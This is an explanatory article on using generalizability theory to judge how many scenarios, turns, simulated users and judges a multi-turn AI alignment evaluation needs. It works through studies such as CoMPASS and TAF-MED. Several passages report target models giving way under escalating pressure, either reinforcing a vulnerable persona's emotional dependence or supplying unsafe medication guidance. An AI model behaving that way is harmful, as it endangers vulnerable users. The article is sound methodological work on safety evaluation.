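# How many turns, raters and prompts make a multi-turn alignment evaluation reliable

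## What does it mean for a multi-turn evaluation to be reliable?

A multi-turn alignment evaluation tests how an AI model behaves over a conversation. A person, a script or a second language model talks with the model under test (the target model) for several turns, each made up of one user message and the target model's reply. A scorer, either a person or another language model, grades the replies against a written rubric, and the evaluator averages the grades into a score. Developers and outside testers use these scores to rank models or to check whether a model stays within some limit.

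An evaluation's score depends on the target model, but also on choices the evaluator could reasonably have made differently, such as which situations to stage, who or what plays the user, how to word the instructions, how many turns to allow, and who grades. An evaluation is reliable to the extent that its scores would be about the same if the evaluator had made other, equally acceptable choices. Evaluators can use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics developed around educational and psychological testing, to estimate how much error each choice adds to a score and then work out how many scenarios, turns or graders a test needs.

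### One evaluation from start to finish

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, in which a user treats the chatbot as a person, bonds with it and comes to depend on it. In rough outline, one conversation has Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, play the user, a persona named Ray who is a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree. It has instructions to raise the pressure in stages. Ray opens with small talk and early on shows appreciation that goes beyond the chatbot's usefulness. In the middle of the conversation he talks of a genuine connection, and towards the end he treats the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in his life. The persona and the kind of pressure together make up the scenario.

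Nobody tells the target model that Ray is simulated. The two talk for at most twelve turns. Ray can stop sooner if the target model resists so firmly that continuing would look implausible, or has complied so fully that there is nothing left to escalate.

A judge model (a language model that scores replies) then grades every turn on seven behaviours, such as accepting the idea that the chatbot has feelings, or endorsing it as a substitute for human company. Grades run from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the attachment. The researchers combine six of the seven grades into three composite scores and average these into an overall score. They ran four personas under five conditions (no pressure, three separate kinds of pressure, and all three at once) with eight target models, and held five conversations for each combination, for a total of 800 conversations and 7,516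 graded turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.139, and an older fast version of xAI's Grok had the highest, 0.987, about seven times as much.

Reliability concerns whether the results would hold if another team reran the test with different but equally defensible choices. Singh and colleagues tested one such choice, the judge, by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 regrade every turn with the same rubric. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed (the rank correlation was .98), but their scores changed a great deal. The first judge, which was the same Claude model that played the users, gave a 0 on 52.4 percent of turns, while GPT-5.2 did so on only 8.9 percent, usually giving a 1 instead. The gap between the lowest and highest model shrank from sevenfold to a factor of 2.4. Of 24 planned comparisons between a pressure condition and its control, 10 were statistically significant under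 one judge but not the other.

The other choices had no such check. A single language model played all four personas, so these data can't show how the target models would have responded to a different simulated user. Different personas might also have changed which models scored best. Even repeating the evaluation with the same settings would produce new conversations. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI agents that serve simulated users, reports that small disturbances grow over the turns until conversations diverge, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. Judges' verdicts also vary with the wording of their instructions and from one run to the next, as *TurnFlow* (2026) notes.

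A reliable evaluation gives consistent scores, but those scores can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Consistency therefore can't establish validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. But reliability comes first, because a thermometer whose readings vary at random can't be accurate in any useful sense.

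### From one error term to several

The older approach, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error:

X = T + E

Reliability is then the share of the variance in X that comes from T. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It is convenient here because the variances of independent effects add up.) But E combines all sources of error into one term. If a model scores 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday, the difference in E could come from the judge, the scenario or luck, and we can't tell which from the equation.

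One test can have several reliabilities, depending on how the tester repeats it. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching material from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), sets out the traditional ones. A tester who gives the same questions on two occasions treats only the occasion as a source of error, and so counts any luck in the choice of questions as true ability. A tester who uses new questions the second time treats both the occasion and the choice of questions as sources of error. Both testers will report their figure as "the reliability", but the second will almost always get a lower one.

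Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser proposed a way out in 1963, in an article that they subtitled "a liberalization of reliability theory". Most researchers, as Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References*, trace the theory to the 1972 monograph *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which the three wrote with H. Nanda and which came out of their work in the 1960s. Their model replaces the single error with a separate term for each source:

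X = T + E₁ + E₂ + ⋯

In a passage of the monograph quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), Cronbach and colleagues argue that people who have to act on a score are almost never interested in the particular questions, tester and moment that produced it, because other questions and another tester would have done as well. Ideally, they would have the average over every acceptable observation, which Cronbach and colleagues called the universe score. In practice, they treat the average of a handful of observations as if it were the universe score, so the question of reliability becomes a question of "accuracy of generalization".

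To use the theory, an evaluator first names the object of measurement, which is whatever they want to tell apart using the scores. In an alignment evaluation, this is usually the target models. A facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the scenario, prompt wording, simulated user or judge. The evaluator treats score differences between target models as signal and those that come from a facet as potential error.

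The evaluator then has to decide which conditions count as acceptable. The theory calls the full set of these the universe of admissible observations. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, stresses that the investigator sets its boundary and that another investigator may set it differently. In Brennan's example, a test of writing ability, one investigator admits only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another would want high school teachers. The same question comes up for GPT-5.2, the second judge in CoMPASS. One clause of the rubric says to give ordinary empathy towards a distressed user a 1, not a 0. Singh and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 applied this clause to all seven behaviours, although it covered only three. It seems more honest to keep GPT-5.2 in the universe and count the disagreement as error than to throw out its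 grades as the product of a faulty instrument. GPT-5.2 is a competent reader of the same rubric, and until somebody rewrites the clause, the next judge may well read it the same way.

Two facets are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other. Both judges graded every conversation, so judges and conversations are crossed. A facet is nested when each of its levels belongs to only one level of another facet. The third conversation between Ray and a Grok model has no particular connection to the third conversation between Ray and a Claude model, so conversations are nested in combinations of scenario and target model. Nesting saves effort, but it also mixes the effects of different facets. If every scenario had its own judge, a low grade might come from an easy scenario or a lenient judge, and no calculation could separate the two. A facet with only one level, such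 as the simulated user in CoMPASS, is worse still. NCME's material calls this "the problem of one": the study cannot estimate how much the facet matters, and any reliability figure computed without it will be biased.

Finally, facets can be random or fixed. A facet is random when the levels in the study stand for a larger set, and fixed when they are the only ones the claim covers. The four personas stand for a wider population of users, so they count as random even without random sampling. The five pressure conditions are fixed because the researchers were interested in exactly those five. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random but judge models as fixed, on the grounds that evaluators choose judges deliberately and seldom mean to generalize to a population of them. That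 is reasonable if the same judge will keep grading. But companies withdraw and replace their models, and a reader who wonders whether a finding would hold with a later judge needs an analysis that treats judges as random. At least one facet must be random, because no measurement is free of error and, as Brennan points out, fixing every facet makes all the error variances zero by definition.

The work then has two stages. In a G study (generalizability study), the evaluator collects pilot data, preferably with all facets crossed and many levels of each, and estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance that each facet and each interaction between facets add to a single score. In a D study (decision study), the evaluator uses those components to predict the error of an untested design, such as one with twice as many scenarios and one fewer judge.

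### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

Take a simple design with two facets. Every target model (p, because the objects of measurement were originally persons) goes through every scenario (s), and every judge (j) grades every result. The variance of a single grade then has seven components:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(s) + σ²(j) + σ²(ps) + σ²(pj) + σ²(sj) + σ²(psj,e)

The first term, σ²(p), is the variance of the universe scores, the real difference between target models. σ²(s) is large if some scenarios provoke worse behaviour than others from all the models, and σ²(j) is large if some judges are harsher than others. σ²(ps) measures how much the models' relative standing changes from one scenario to the next, and σ²(pj) measures how much the judges disagree about which models are better. σ²(sj) is large if some judges are especially harsh on particular scenarios. The last term combines the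 three-way interaction with everything that the design leaves out, including random variation between runs.

Averaging over nₛ scenarios and nⱼ judges shrinks each component by the number of levels that it is averaged over. What counts as error depends on what the score is for. If only the order of the models matters, the error is the relative error variance:

σ²(δ) = σ²(ps)/nₛ + σ²(pj)/nⱼ + σ²(psj,e)/(nₛnⱼ)

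If the level of the score matters, the error is the absolute error variance, which has three more terms:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(s)/nₛ + σ²(j)/nⱼ + σ²(sj)/(nₛnⱼ)

A judge who adds half a point to every model leaves the ranking alone, so σ²(j) is missing from the first formula. The same half point can push a model over a limit, so it belongs in the second. Each kind of error has its own coefficient, the share of the variance in the averaged scores that is real difference between models:

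Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)]

Eρ², the generalizability coefficient, suits a ranking. Φ, the dependability coefficient, suits a pass mark or any comparison with a score from a study that used other scenarios or judges. Both run from 0 to 1, and Φ is never higher than Eρ². The two judges in CoMPASS illustrate the difference, since their scores roughly fit the pattern of a large σ²(j) and a small σ²(pj). A buyer who wanted the least clingy chatbot could rely on either judge. But if a regulator set a pass mark of 0.5 on the overall score, four of the eight models would pass under the first judge. Under the second, the control conversations alone, in which the user applies no pressure, average 1.207.

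Brennan's writing test shows the arithmetic. The objects of measurement are writers, and the facets are essay topics and raters. (Brennan calls the topics prompts, but they differ in content, so they correspond to scenarios and not to alternative wordings of one instruction.) The components are .25 for writers, .06 for topics, .02 for raters, .15 for writers by topics, .04 for writers by raters, .00 for topics by raters and .12 for the rest. With three topics and two raters:

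σ²(δ) = .15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6 = .09

σ²(Δ) = .09 + .06/3 + .02/2 + .00/6 = .12

This gives Eρ² = .25/.34 = .74 and Φ = .25/.37 = .68. Suppose another investigator wants to draw conclusions about these three topics only. Topics become a fixed facet, the .05 from the writers-by-topics interaction moves from the error to the signal, and Eρ² rises to .30/.34 = .88. The essays and grades are the same, but the coefficient is higher because the investigator is making a narrower claim.

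In this example, the Spearman–Brown formula, the classical way to predict how lengthening a test changes its reliability, overestimates the gain. It predicts that doubling the number of topics will raise reliability from .74 to .85. The correct figure is .82, because more topics don't reduce the raters' disagreement over particular writers.

A much older study is closer to a multi-turn evaluation than the writing test is. Gleser, Green and Winget (1978), as Shavelson and Webb report, measured psychological impairment in 20 survivors of a disaster. Two interviewers each talked with every survivor, and two raters scored the interviews. The interviewers had much the same role as a simulated user, and the raters had the role of a judge. For anxiety, the variance between survivors was 1.84, and the interaction between survivors and interviewers was nearly as large at 1.82. The interaction between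 survivors and raters was much smaller at .27. One interviewer and one rater gave a coefficient of .33, and two of each gave .56. By the same formula, going from two raters to four would raise .56 only to .61, while going from two interviewers to four would raise it to .70. These estimates are rough because the study had only 20 survivors and two interviewers, but they suggest that checking only the scorers is not enough when the conversation itself can vary.

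### How to estimate the components

The traditional method is analysis of variance. For each source the analyst computes a mean square, a measure of how widely the averages for its levels spread around the overall average. Each mean square mixes several variance components in known proportions. The analyst therefore sets the observed mean squares equal to their expected values and solves the resulting equations. For the target models in the two-facet design the solution is

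σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(ps) − MS(pj) + MS(psj)] / (nₛnⱼ)

The subtractions remove the part of the spread in the models' averages that comes from error. In an exercise of Brennan's with five tasks and six raters, the four mean squares give a component of (6.20 − 1.60 − .26 + .16)/30 = 4.50/30 = .15. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of judge bias in language-model benchmarks, estimates its components the same way.

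Analysis of variance works best on a complete and balanced table. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is little affected by gaps in the data, which is useful when some conversations end early or a judge returns something that a program cannot read. The analyst fits a mixed-effects model in which each random facet and each interaction has its own variance. The software then searches for the variances that make the observed data most probable, correcting for the fact that the averages were also estimated. Messing estimates components by REML with lme4, a free R package.

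Neither method can estimate variance components precisely from only a few levels. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of these components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. The component for the objects of measurement, on which everything else depends, tends to be among the least precisely estimated, because errors in all the other components affect it. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative estimate, which is impossible for a variance. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with zero, which is sensible but slightly biases the results.

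### When reruns agree but scores do not generalize

Evaluators often check a judge model's reliability by running it several times on the same material and seeing whether its judgments agree. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how far this can mislead, using data simulated from variances chosen in advance. The figures therefore illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real model.

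In the example, 120 learners of English each write a request to a professor for more time on an assignment. Three judge models rate how appropriate each request is, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each judge rates every text five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The wordings differ in details such as the order of the descriptors. The texts are the objects of measurement, and the facets are prompt wording, judge model and rerun.

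Kishore starts with the usual check. For each of the 12 combinations of a wording and a judge, Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) lies between .91 and .94 across the five reruns. By the ordinary standards of the field every one of the 12 looks excellent. The G study gives these components:

| Source of variance | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
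| Texts (the signal) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Severity of prompt wordings | .053 | 3.3% |
| Severity of judge models | .077 | 4.8% |
| Wordings reorder the texts | .052 | 3.2% |
| Judges reorder the texts | .154 | 9.5% |
| Severity of a wording depends on the judge | .009 | 0.5% |
| Text × wording × judge | .072 | 4.5% |
| Reruns and everything else | .108 | 6.7% |

For a single rating from one judge with one wording, the relative error variance is the sum of the four components that can change the order of the texts: .052 + .154 + .072 + .108 = .386. So Eρ² is 1.089/1.475, or .74. Adding the three severity components gives an absolute error variance of .525 and a Φ of .67.

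The median alpha is .93 rather than .74 because every rerun uses the same judge and the same wording, so whatever is peculiar to that pair recurs each time and looks like a property of the text. Moving the three interaction components from the error to the signal gives (1.089 + .052 + .154 + .072)/1.475 = .93, which is the rerun figure. Rerun agreement is thus also a generalizability coefficient, but for a universe that contains one judge and one wording. In points on the rating scale, the rerun component alone implies a typical error of about a third of a point (the square root of .108), while the full absolute error is about .72 of a point.

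The D study then predicts what other designs would achieve:

| Wordings × judges × reruns | Calls per text | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Five reruns take five times as many calls as one rating and raise Eρ² from .74 to .78. Four calls, spread over two wordings and two judges, raise it to .88. Even an unlimited number of reruns would remove only the .108, which leaves Eρ² at .80 for one judge with one wording. Three judges with one wording (three calls) give a higher Eρ² than one judge with four wordings (four calls), because disagreement between judges about particular texts is the largest source of error in the table.

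That ranking of the sources was built into the simulation, so it is not evidence about real judges. The estimates are also less precise than their three decimals suggest. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from .020 to 4.136 for the judges' severity component, estimated from only three judges, and from .016 to .996 for the wording component, estimated from four wordings. Φ includes both components, so it is uncertain too. Real safety ratings give some support on the main point. When Messing decomposed the variance of the mean score on a set of items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, repeated calls contributed less than half a percent and the choice of judge contributed 43.8 percent.

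However, the conclusion about reruns may not apply to conversations. In Kishore's example, a rerun means grading a fixed text again. In a multi-turn evaluation, it can also mean holding the whole conversation again, with a simulated user who says something different in the second turn and a target model that reacts to it. A judge can give nearly identical scores each time it grades the same transcript, even if a new conversation would produce a quite different one. The design therefore needs to account for repeated grading and repeated conversation separately.

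Kishore also calculates reliability with the three judges treated as fixed. With four wordings and one rerun, Eρ² rises from .93 to .98 and Φ from .90 to .96, because the aim is now to measure these judges' shared verdict on a text. Both sets of figures are correct, but the higher ones apply to this panel's verdict and the lower ones to how capable judge models in general would score the text. Neither set would drop if all the judges favoured longer answers, as Kishore's simulated judges do.

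## How is a multi-turn evaluation written as a measurement design?

A measurement design for a multi-turn evaluation lists every point where chance can affect the conversations or the grading. The easiest design to build estimates one number, the mean score of a single target model.

### One target model

Suppose an evaluator writes several scenarios (s) and has several simulated users (u), each a different language model, act out every scenario. Scenarios and simulated users are then crossed. Each pairing of the two produces a few conversations (c), which are nested in the pairing, and each conversation has several turns (t), which are nested in the conversation. Every judge (j) grades every turn, so judges are crossed with everything else. One grade is then the target model's true mean, μ, plus a deviation for each source:

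X = μ + s + u + j + su + sj + uj + c + cj + t + e

The last term, e, holds a judge's quirks about a single turn and the luck of a single grading run.

Provided that the deviations are independent, averaging shrinks each variance by the number of separate draws that go into the mean. Ten scenarios supply ten draws of s, however many conversations the evaluator runs on them. Two judges supply two draws of j, however much they read. Every conversation is new, so c has as many draws as there are conversations. The error variance of the mean score is therefore

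σ²(s)/ns + σ²(u)/nu + σ²(j)/nj
+ σ²(su)/(ns·nu) + σ²(sj)/(ns·nj) + σ²(uj)/(nu·nj)
+ σ²(c)/(ns·nu·nc) + σ²(cj)/(ns·nu·nc·nj)
+ σ²(t)/(ns·nu·nc·nt) + σ²(e)/(ns·nu·nc·nt·nj)

where ns, nu and nj are the numbers of scenarios, simulated users and judges, nc is the number of conversations per pairing, and nt is the number of turns per conversation. The divisors follow the same rule as in Brennan's writing test, except that a nested facet also brings in the facets that it sits inside.

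A full expansion has an eleventh term, for a judge who is harsh on one particular pairing of scenario and simulated user. The formula includes this term in σ²(cj), which is exact when each pairing has one conversation but slightly understates the error when it has more.

The table below shows a worked example of a design with 10 scenarios, 4 simulated users, 2 conversations per scenario-user pair, 5 turns and 2 judges. The variance components are invented and are given in squared points on a 0 to 3 scale.

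| Component | What it measures | Value | Divisor | Left in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(s) | Some scenarios draw higher scores | .06 | 10 | .0060 |
| σ²(u) | Some simulated users draw higher scores | .02 | 4 | .0050 |
| σ²(j) | Some judges are harsher | .08 | 2 | .0400 |
| σ²(su) | A scenario works differently with a particular simulated user | .02 | 40 | .0005 |
| σ²(sj) | A judge is harsher on particular scenarios | .02 | 20 | .0010 |
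| σ²(uj) | A judge is harsher when a particular simulated user is talking | .01 | 8 | .0013 |
| σ²(c) | Conversations differ under identical settings | .06 | 80 | .0008 |
| σ²(cj) | Judges disagree about a whole conversation | .02 | 160 | .0001 |
| σ²(t) | Turns within a conversation differ | .20 | 400 | .0005 |
| σ²(e) | Judges disagree about a single turn, and everything else | .15 | 800 | .0002 |

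The total is about .055, and its square root, the standard error, is .235 of a point. With only one target model there is no variance between models, so Eρ² and Φ are undefined and the standard error is the only result. Turns have the largest component in the table but contribute only about one percent of the error variance, because the mean averages over 400 of them. The number of turns appears in only the last two divisors, so even infinitely long conversations would lower the standard error only to .234, while a third judge would lower it to .203.

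Messing shows that when an evaluator ignores the terms that more data can't shrink, adding data can make a confidence interval less reliable. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' replies, the usual 95 percent confidence interval from one judge with one prompt wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, it contained the right answer only 78 percent of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed it around that one judge's own average.

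### Turns as samples and turns as positions

The formula treats the turns of a conversation as interchangeable draws, which is reasonable if a user asks a dozen everyday questions in no special order, but not if the script escalates. In CoMPASS, each persona's opening message is fixed, and the simulated user then follows separate instructions for turns 2 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12, so turn 10 does not measure the same thing as turn 2.

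*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) shows how much position can matter. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with three fixed user messages. In the first message, someone with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The next two pursue the same aim less directly, for example by asking what a pharmacy might supply. Across eight target models, 26.4 percent of first replies, 63.0 percent of second replies and 53.1 percent of third replies gave unsafe guidance. If an evaluator treats the three turns as random draws, the 37-point rise from the first turn to the second goes into σ²(t) and counts as noise, although the script produces it every time.

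The alternative is to treat position as a separate facet. It is crossed with conversations, since every full conversation has a turn 2, and it is fixed, since the claim concerns only these positions. As with the fixed topics in the writing test, its interaction with the object of measurement then counts as signal instead of error. A model that gives way only at turn 10 has a different true score from one that gives way throughout. Variation in the effect of position between scenarios, simulated users and conversations still counts as error.

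An evaluator can also estimate separate variance components for each stage of the script, along with the correlations between stages. This approach is called multivariate generalizability theory. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, applies it to eight rating scales used on 419 school texts. For a conversation, the correlations would show whether models that slip early also slip late, and the evaluator could give late turns more weight. Because this design treats turn position as fixed, though, the results for a twelve-turn script don't extend to turn 40.

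Even unscripted turns are not independent observations, because each reply depends on what came before. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested associations between turn-level measurements and labels in 202 conversations between people and chatbots. With all turns pooled, 65 associations looked significant. After Schessl allowed for the dependence between turns and resampled whole conversations, 35 did. One of the four users supplied 79 percent of the data, so the proportion may not carry over to other conversations, but the dependence that caused the drop does. The term σ²(c) captures the level that the turns of one conversation share. If neighbouring turns are still alike after accounting for that level, dividing σ²(t) by the number of turns understates the error, because the effective number of turns is smaller than the count.

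### The choice of score

The TAF-MED labels give a different failure rate for each way of turning a conversation into a score:

| Score | Percent unsafe |
|---|---|
| First reply | 26.4 |
| Mean over the three turns | 47.5 |
| Last reply | 53.1 |
| Any reply, among conversations with a safe first reply | 61.4 |
| Any reply, among all conversations | 71.6 |

The design also depends on the score. The ten-term formula applies to a mean over turns. For a score based on the worst turn, each conversation yields one value per judge, so the turn terms merge into σ²(c) and σ²(cj), leaving eight terms. The number of turns is then part of the score's definition, because a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong.

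Taking the worst turn also converts a judge's random mistakes into bias. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of safe turns, independently of one another. Over 12 turns, it will flag 1 − .98¹², or about 22 percent, of safe conversations, and running more conversations won't lower that rate. A majority vote of three such judges on each turn would lower it to about 1.4 percent, if their mistakes were also independent of each other. So it matters whether the evaluator combines the judges before or after picking the worst turn.

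A score can also rest on the last reply alone. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a set of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, does this for its multi-turn conversations, most of which have three turns. The judges read the whole conversation but grade only the final reply, on the grounds that good advice which the model later abandons does not help the user. That argument does not extend to dangerous advice, which the user has already received by the time the model gives a safe reply. In TAF-MED, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. Grading every turn produces more observations, but they may be less reliable. In DistressBench, the clinicians agreed moderately well about final replies (a kappa of .64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their turn-by-turn labels were too unreliable to use.

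A verdict on the whole conversation has the same eight-term structure as a worst-turn score. It lets the judge weigh a lapse against a recovery, but the scores don't show which turn caused a problem.

Some evaluators instead record the turn of the first failure. Conversations that never fail have no such turn, and dropping them would discard the best behaviour. In CoMPASS, neither Claude model reached the researchers' threshold for giving in when all three pressures were combined, so an average over failed conversations would not exist for the two most resistant models. Survival analysis, a set of methods developed for data such as times to death, keeps these conversations as "censored": the failure, if there is one, lies beyond the last turn observed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to runs of up to 20 steps, where the event is the first time an agent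 makes a claim that ends the run. The chance h(t) of the event at step t, given that it has not happened yet, follows

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + Xβ

The αₜ are separate baselines for each step, so position enters as a fixed condition, and Xβ represents the effects of the model and the experimental setting. The paper also reports the average number of steps before the event, counting up to step 20. Any such result depends on the definition of failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a training method for models that handle images and text, therefore tests four failure thresholds. The chance of lasting ten turns was higher with its method at all four.

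A less obvious problem with conditional scores is that they compare models on different scenarios, even though the evaluator gave every model the same 500. The 61.4 percent in the table covers only the 2,915 of 4,000 conversations that began safely, and these differ from model to model. A model that fails the hardest scenarios in its first reply is never tested for persistence on them. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the first-reply score and the conditional score.

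### Comparing two target models

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If both go through the same scenarios with the same simulated users and judges, anything that raises or lowers both scores equally disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The part that remains is each facet's interaction with the model (m). The error variance of the difference is

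2 × [σ²(ms)/ns + σ²(mu)/nu + σ²(mj)/nj
+ σ²(msu)/(ns·nu) + σ²(msj)/(ns·nj) + σ²(muj)/(nu·nj)
+ σ²(c)/(ns·nu·nc) + σ²(cj)/(ns·nu·nc·nj)
+ σ²(t)/(ns·nu·nc·nt) + σ²(e)/(ns·nu·nc·nt·nj)]

The factor of 2 appears because both models contribute error. The last four terms remain in full because each model has its own conversations. The whole expression is twice the relative error variance σ²(δ), written for a more complex design.

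In the invented example, two models tested on separate scenarios, simulated users and judges would differ with a standard error of .333. Suppose that three-quarters of each of the first six components is common to both models. Testing them on the same material then lowers the standard error to .173, at no extra cost. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction and recommends it wherever practicable. The general formula is

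Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

so the gain depends on how far the two models agree about which items are hard.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the noise from differences in question difficulty, and much of the remaining noise is run-to-run variation in the models' answers, which repetition can reduce. Repeating conversations in a multi-turn evaluation should likewise help more with comparing models than with estimating one model's absolute score, although HumanEval has neither a simulated user nor a judge.

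How much cancels in a paired comparison depends on what the two models share. In TAF-MED the user's messages are fixed, so the models can be paired turn by turn. A simulated user that reacts to each reply will say different things to different models, so after the opening message the models share only the scenario and the instructions. The statistical model has to include the shared unit. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 exam questions. With a random effect only for the subject area, the standard error of a difference was .0157, close to the unpaired value. Adding a random effect for the question lowered it to .0130.

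Pairing does not reduce σ²(mj), the variance from the model-by-judge interaction. A judge that prefers one model's style favours that model in every conversation, so adding scenarios won't average out the advantage. Messing's framework has no term for this interaction, as Messing acknowledges.

### Pairwise preference benchmarks

In a preference benchmark, a person or a judge model sees two models' replies side by side and picks the better one. Because the rater compares the replies directly, the difficulty of the scenario and the severity of the rater cancel out. The object of measurement is therefore the difference between two models, and the error comes from the interactions in the last formula. The amount of noise also depends on which two models are compared. Wang points out that the difference between two similar models can be far less noisy than the difference between either one and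 a baseline, which a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show.

A forced choice also discards the size of the difference, which adds another kind of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored each response in a pair separately on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were .19 and .36 points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. When forced to choose, the same judges still picked winners, and on many questions with almost equal scores the winner changed from one run to the next. Side-by-side comparison can also magnify a judge's preference for irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding a distracting feature to one response flipped pairwise choices more often than it flipped the order of separate scores.

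The evaluator can avoid the forced choice and keep the pairing by having each judge score both replies, then subtracting one score from the other. Messing compared the two formats on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches. With a single judge, pairwise choices agreed with the human voter slightly more often than 1-to-5 scores did, 68.3 against 67.0 percent. When averaged over three judges and five prompt wordings, the scores agreed more often, 72.5 against 69.6 percent. One likely reason is that scores preserve small differences, which can add up across judges, while a forced choice records each one only as a win or a loss.

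### The design of CoMPASS

The scenario facet in CoMPASS consists of four personas, treated as random, and five conditions, treated as fixed. The design cannot estimate σ²(u) because one language model plays every persona. Crossing the personas and conditions with eight target models gives 160 combinations, each with five nested conversations.

Singh and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to the primary judge's 7,516 turn-level scores. It has fixed effects for target model, condition and their interaction, and random effects for persona and conversation. The table shows how the random variance divides, in percent:

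| Score | Persona | Conversation | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.1 | 18.0 | 78.9 |
| Anthropomorphism | 4.9 | 21.0 | 74.1 |
| Attachment | 4.4 | 19.5 | 76.1 |
| Dependency | 4.2 | 21.2 | 74.6 |

These are shares of the variance that the fixed effects don't explain. For the overall score, target model and condition account for 42.8 percent of the total variance, so conversation, for example, accounts for about 10 percent of the total.

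The researchers could estimate the conversation term only because they used turn-level scores. If each conversation had only a single average score, its own effect would be indistinguishable from the residual. With 5 to 12 scored turns per conversation, they could estimate how much more similar two turns' scores are when the turns come from the same conversation.

Singh and colleagues did not call the small persona share negligible, because they had decided in advance to do so only if the standard deviation between personas was below 15 percent of the residual standard deviation. For the overall score, it was 19.8 percent. The error formula gives a stronger reason for caution. Each target model's mean averages over about 940 turns and 100 conversations but only four personas, so the persona term supplies about three-quarters of the error that these components imply. It is also the least certain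 of the three components, since it is estimated from only four personas.

The statistical model has no term for the interaction between persona and target model. If one chatbot is especially warm towards the widower, all five of their conversations in a given condition score higher, and the excess goes into the conversation term. Some of the 18 percent is therefore systematic, and repeating conversations would not average it away. This is a serious gap when comparing two target models, because the persona effect they share cancels out while the interaction remains in the difference between their scores. The statistical model also has no term for turn position, so the trend that the script was written to produce is included in the residual along with the noise. It has no term for judges because the analysis uses only one judge's scores.

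The researchers compared target models directly with a paired test over the 20 combinations of persona and condition. The test separated 24 of the 28 pairs of models, including the two Claude models, whose averages differ by only .12. But the 20 combinations repeat the same four personas under five conditions, so for a claim about users in general, the sample size is closer to four than to 20.

Early endings complicate the design further. About a fifth of the 9,600 scheduled turns never took place, and the missing turns are late ones, where the pressure would have been greatest. Only simulated users in the pressure condition could stop early, so nearly all control conversations ran to 12 turns while the others averaged about nine. The reasons for stopping also differed by model. Of each model's 80 pressure conversations, 71 ended with Claude Haiku 4.5 refusing, and 74 ended with Gemini 3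 Flash giving in completely.

The main analysis averages each conversation's scores over the turns it had. As a check, Singh and colleagues filled in the missing turns in two ways. The first method repeated the last score. The second entered zeros after a refusal and the conversation's highest score after a surrender. The same six of the eight models showed a significant effect of combined pressure each time, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The ratio between the highest and lowest model rose from 7.1 to 9.5 with the first method and to 9.2 with the second, so the main analysis was conservative for that comparison.

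Filled-in scores are unsuitable for estimating variance components, though, because they are copies or constants and make the turns of a conversation look more alike than real turns would have been. Standard survival analysis is also a poor fit. It assumes that the conversations cut short were as likely to fail later as those that continued, but these simulated users often stopped because the target model had shown that it would not give way.

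## How many turns should each conversation have?

Some behaviours take several turns to appear, so a short conversation misses them. Each additional scored turn also makes the average score more precise, though by less than a turn from a new conversation would. An evaluator can calculate this gain in precision from pilot data. The number of turns a behaviour needs is harder to determine, because it depends on what kind of conversation the evaluator wants to make a claim about.

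### Results at different lengths

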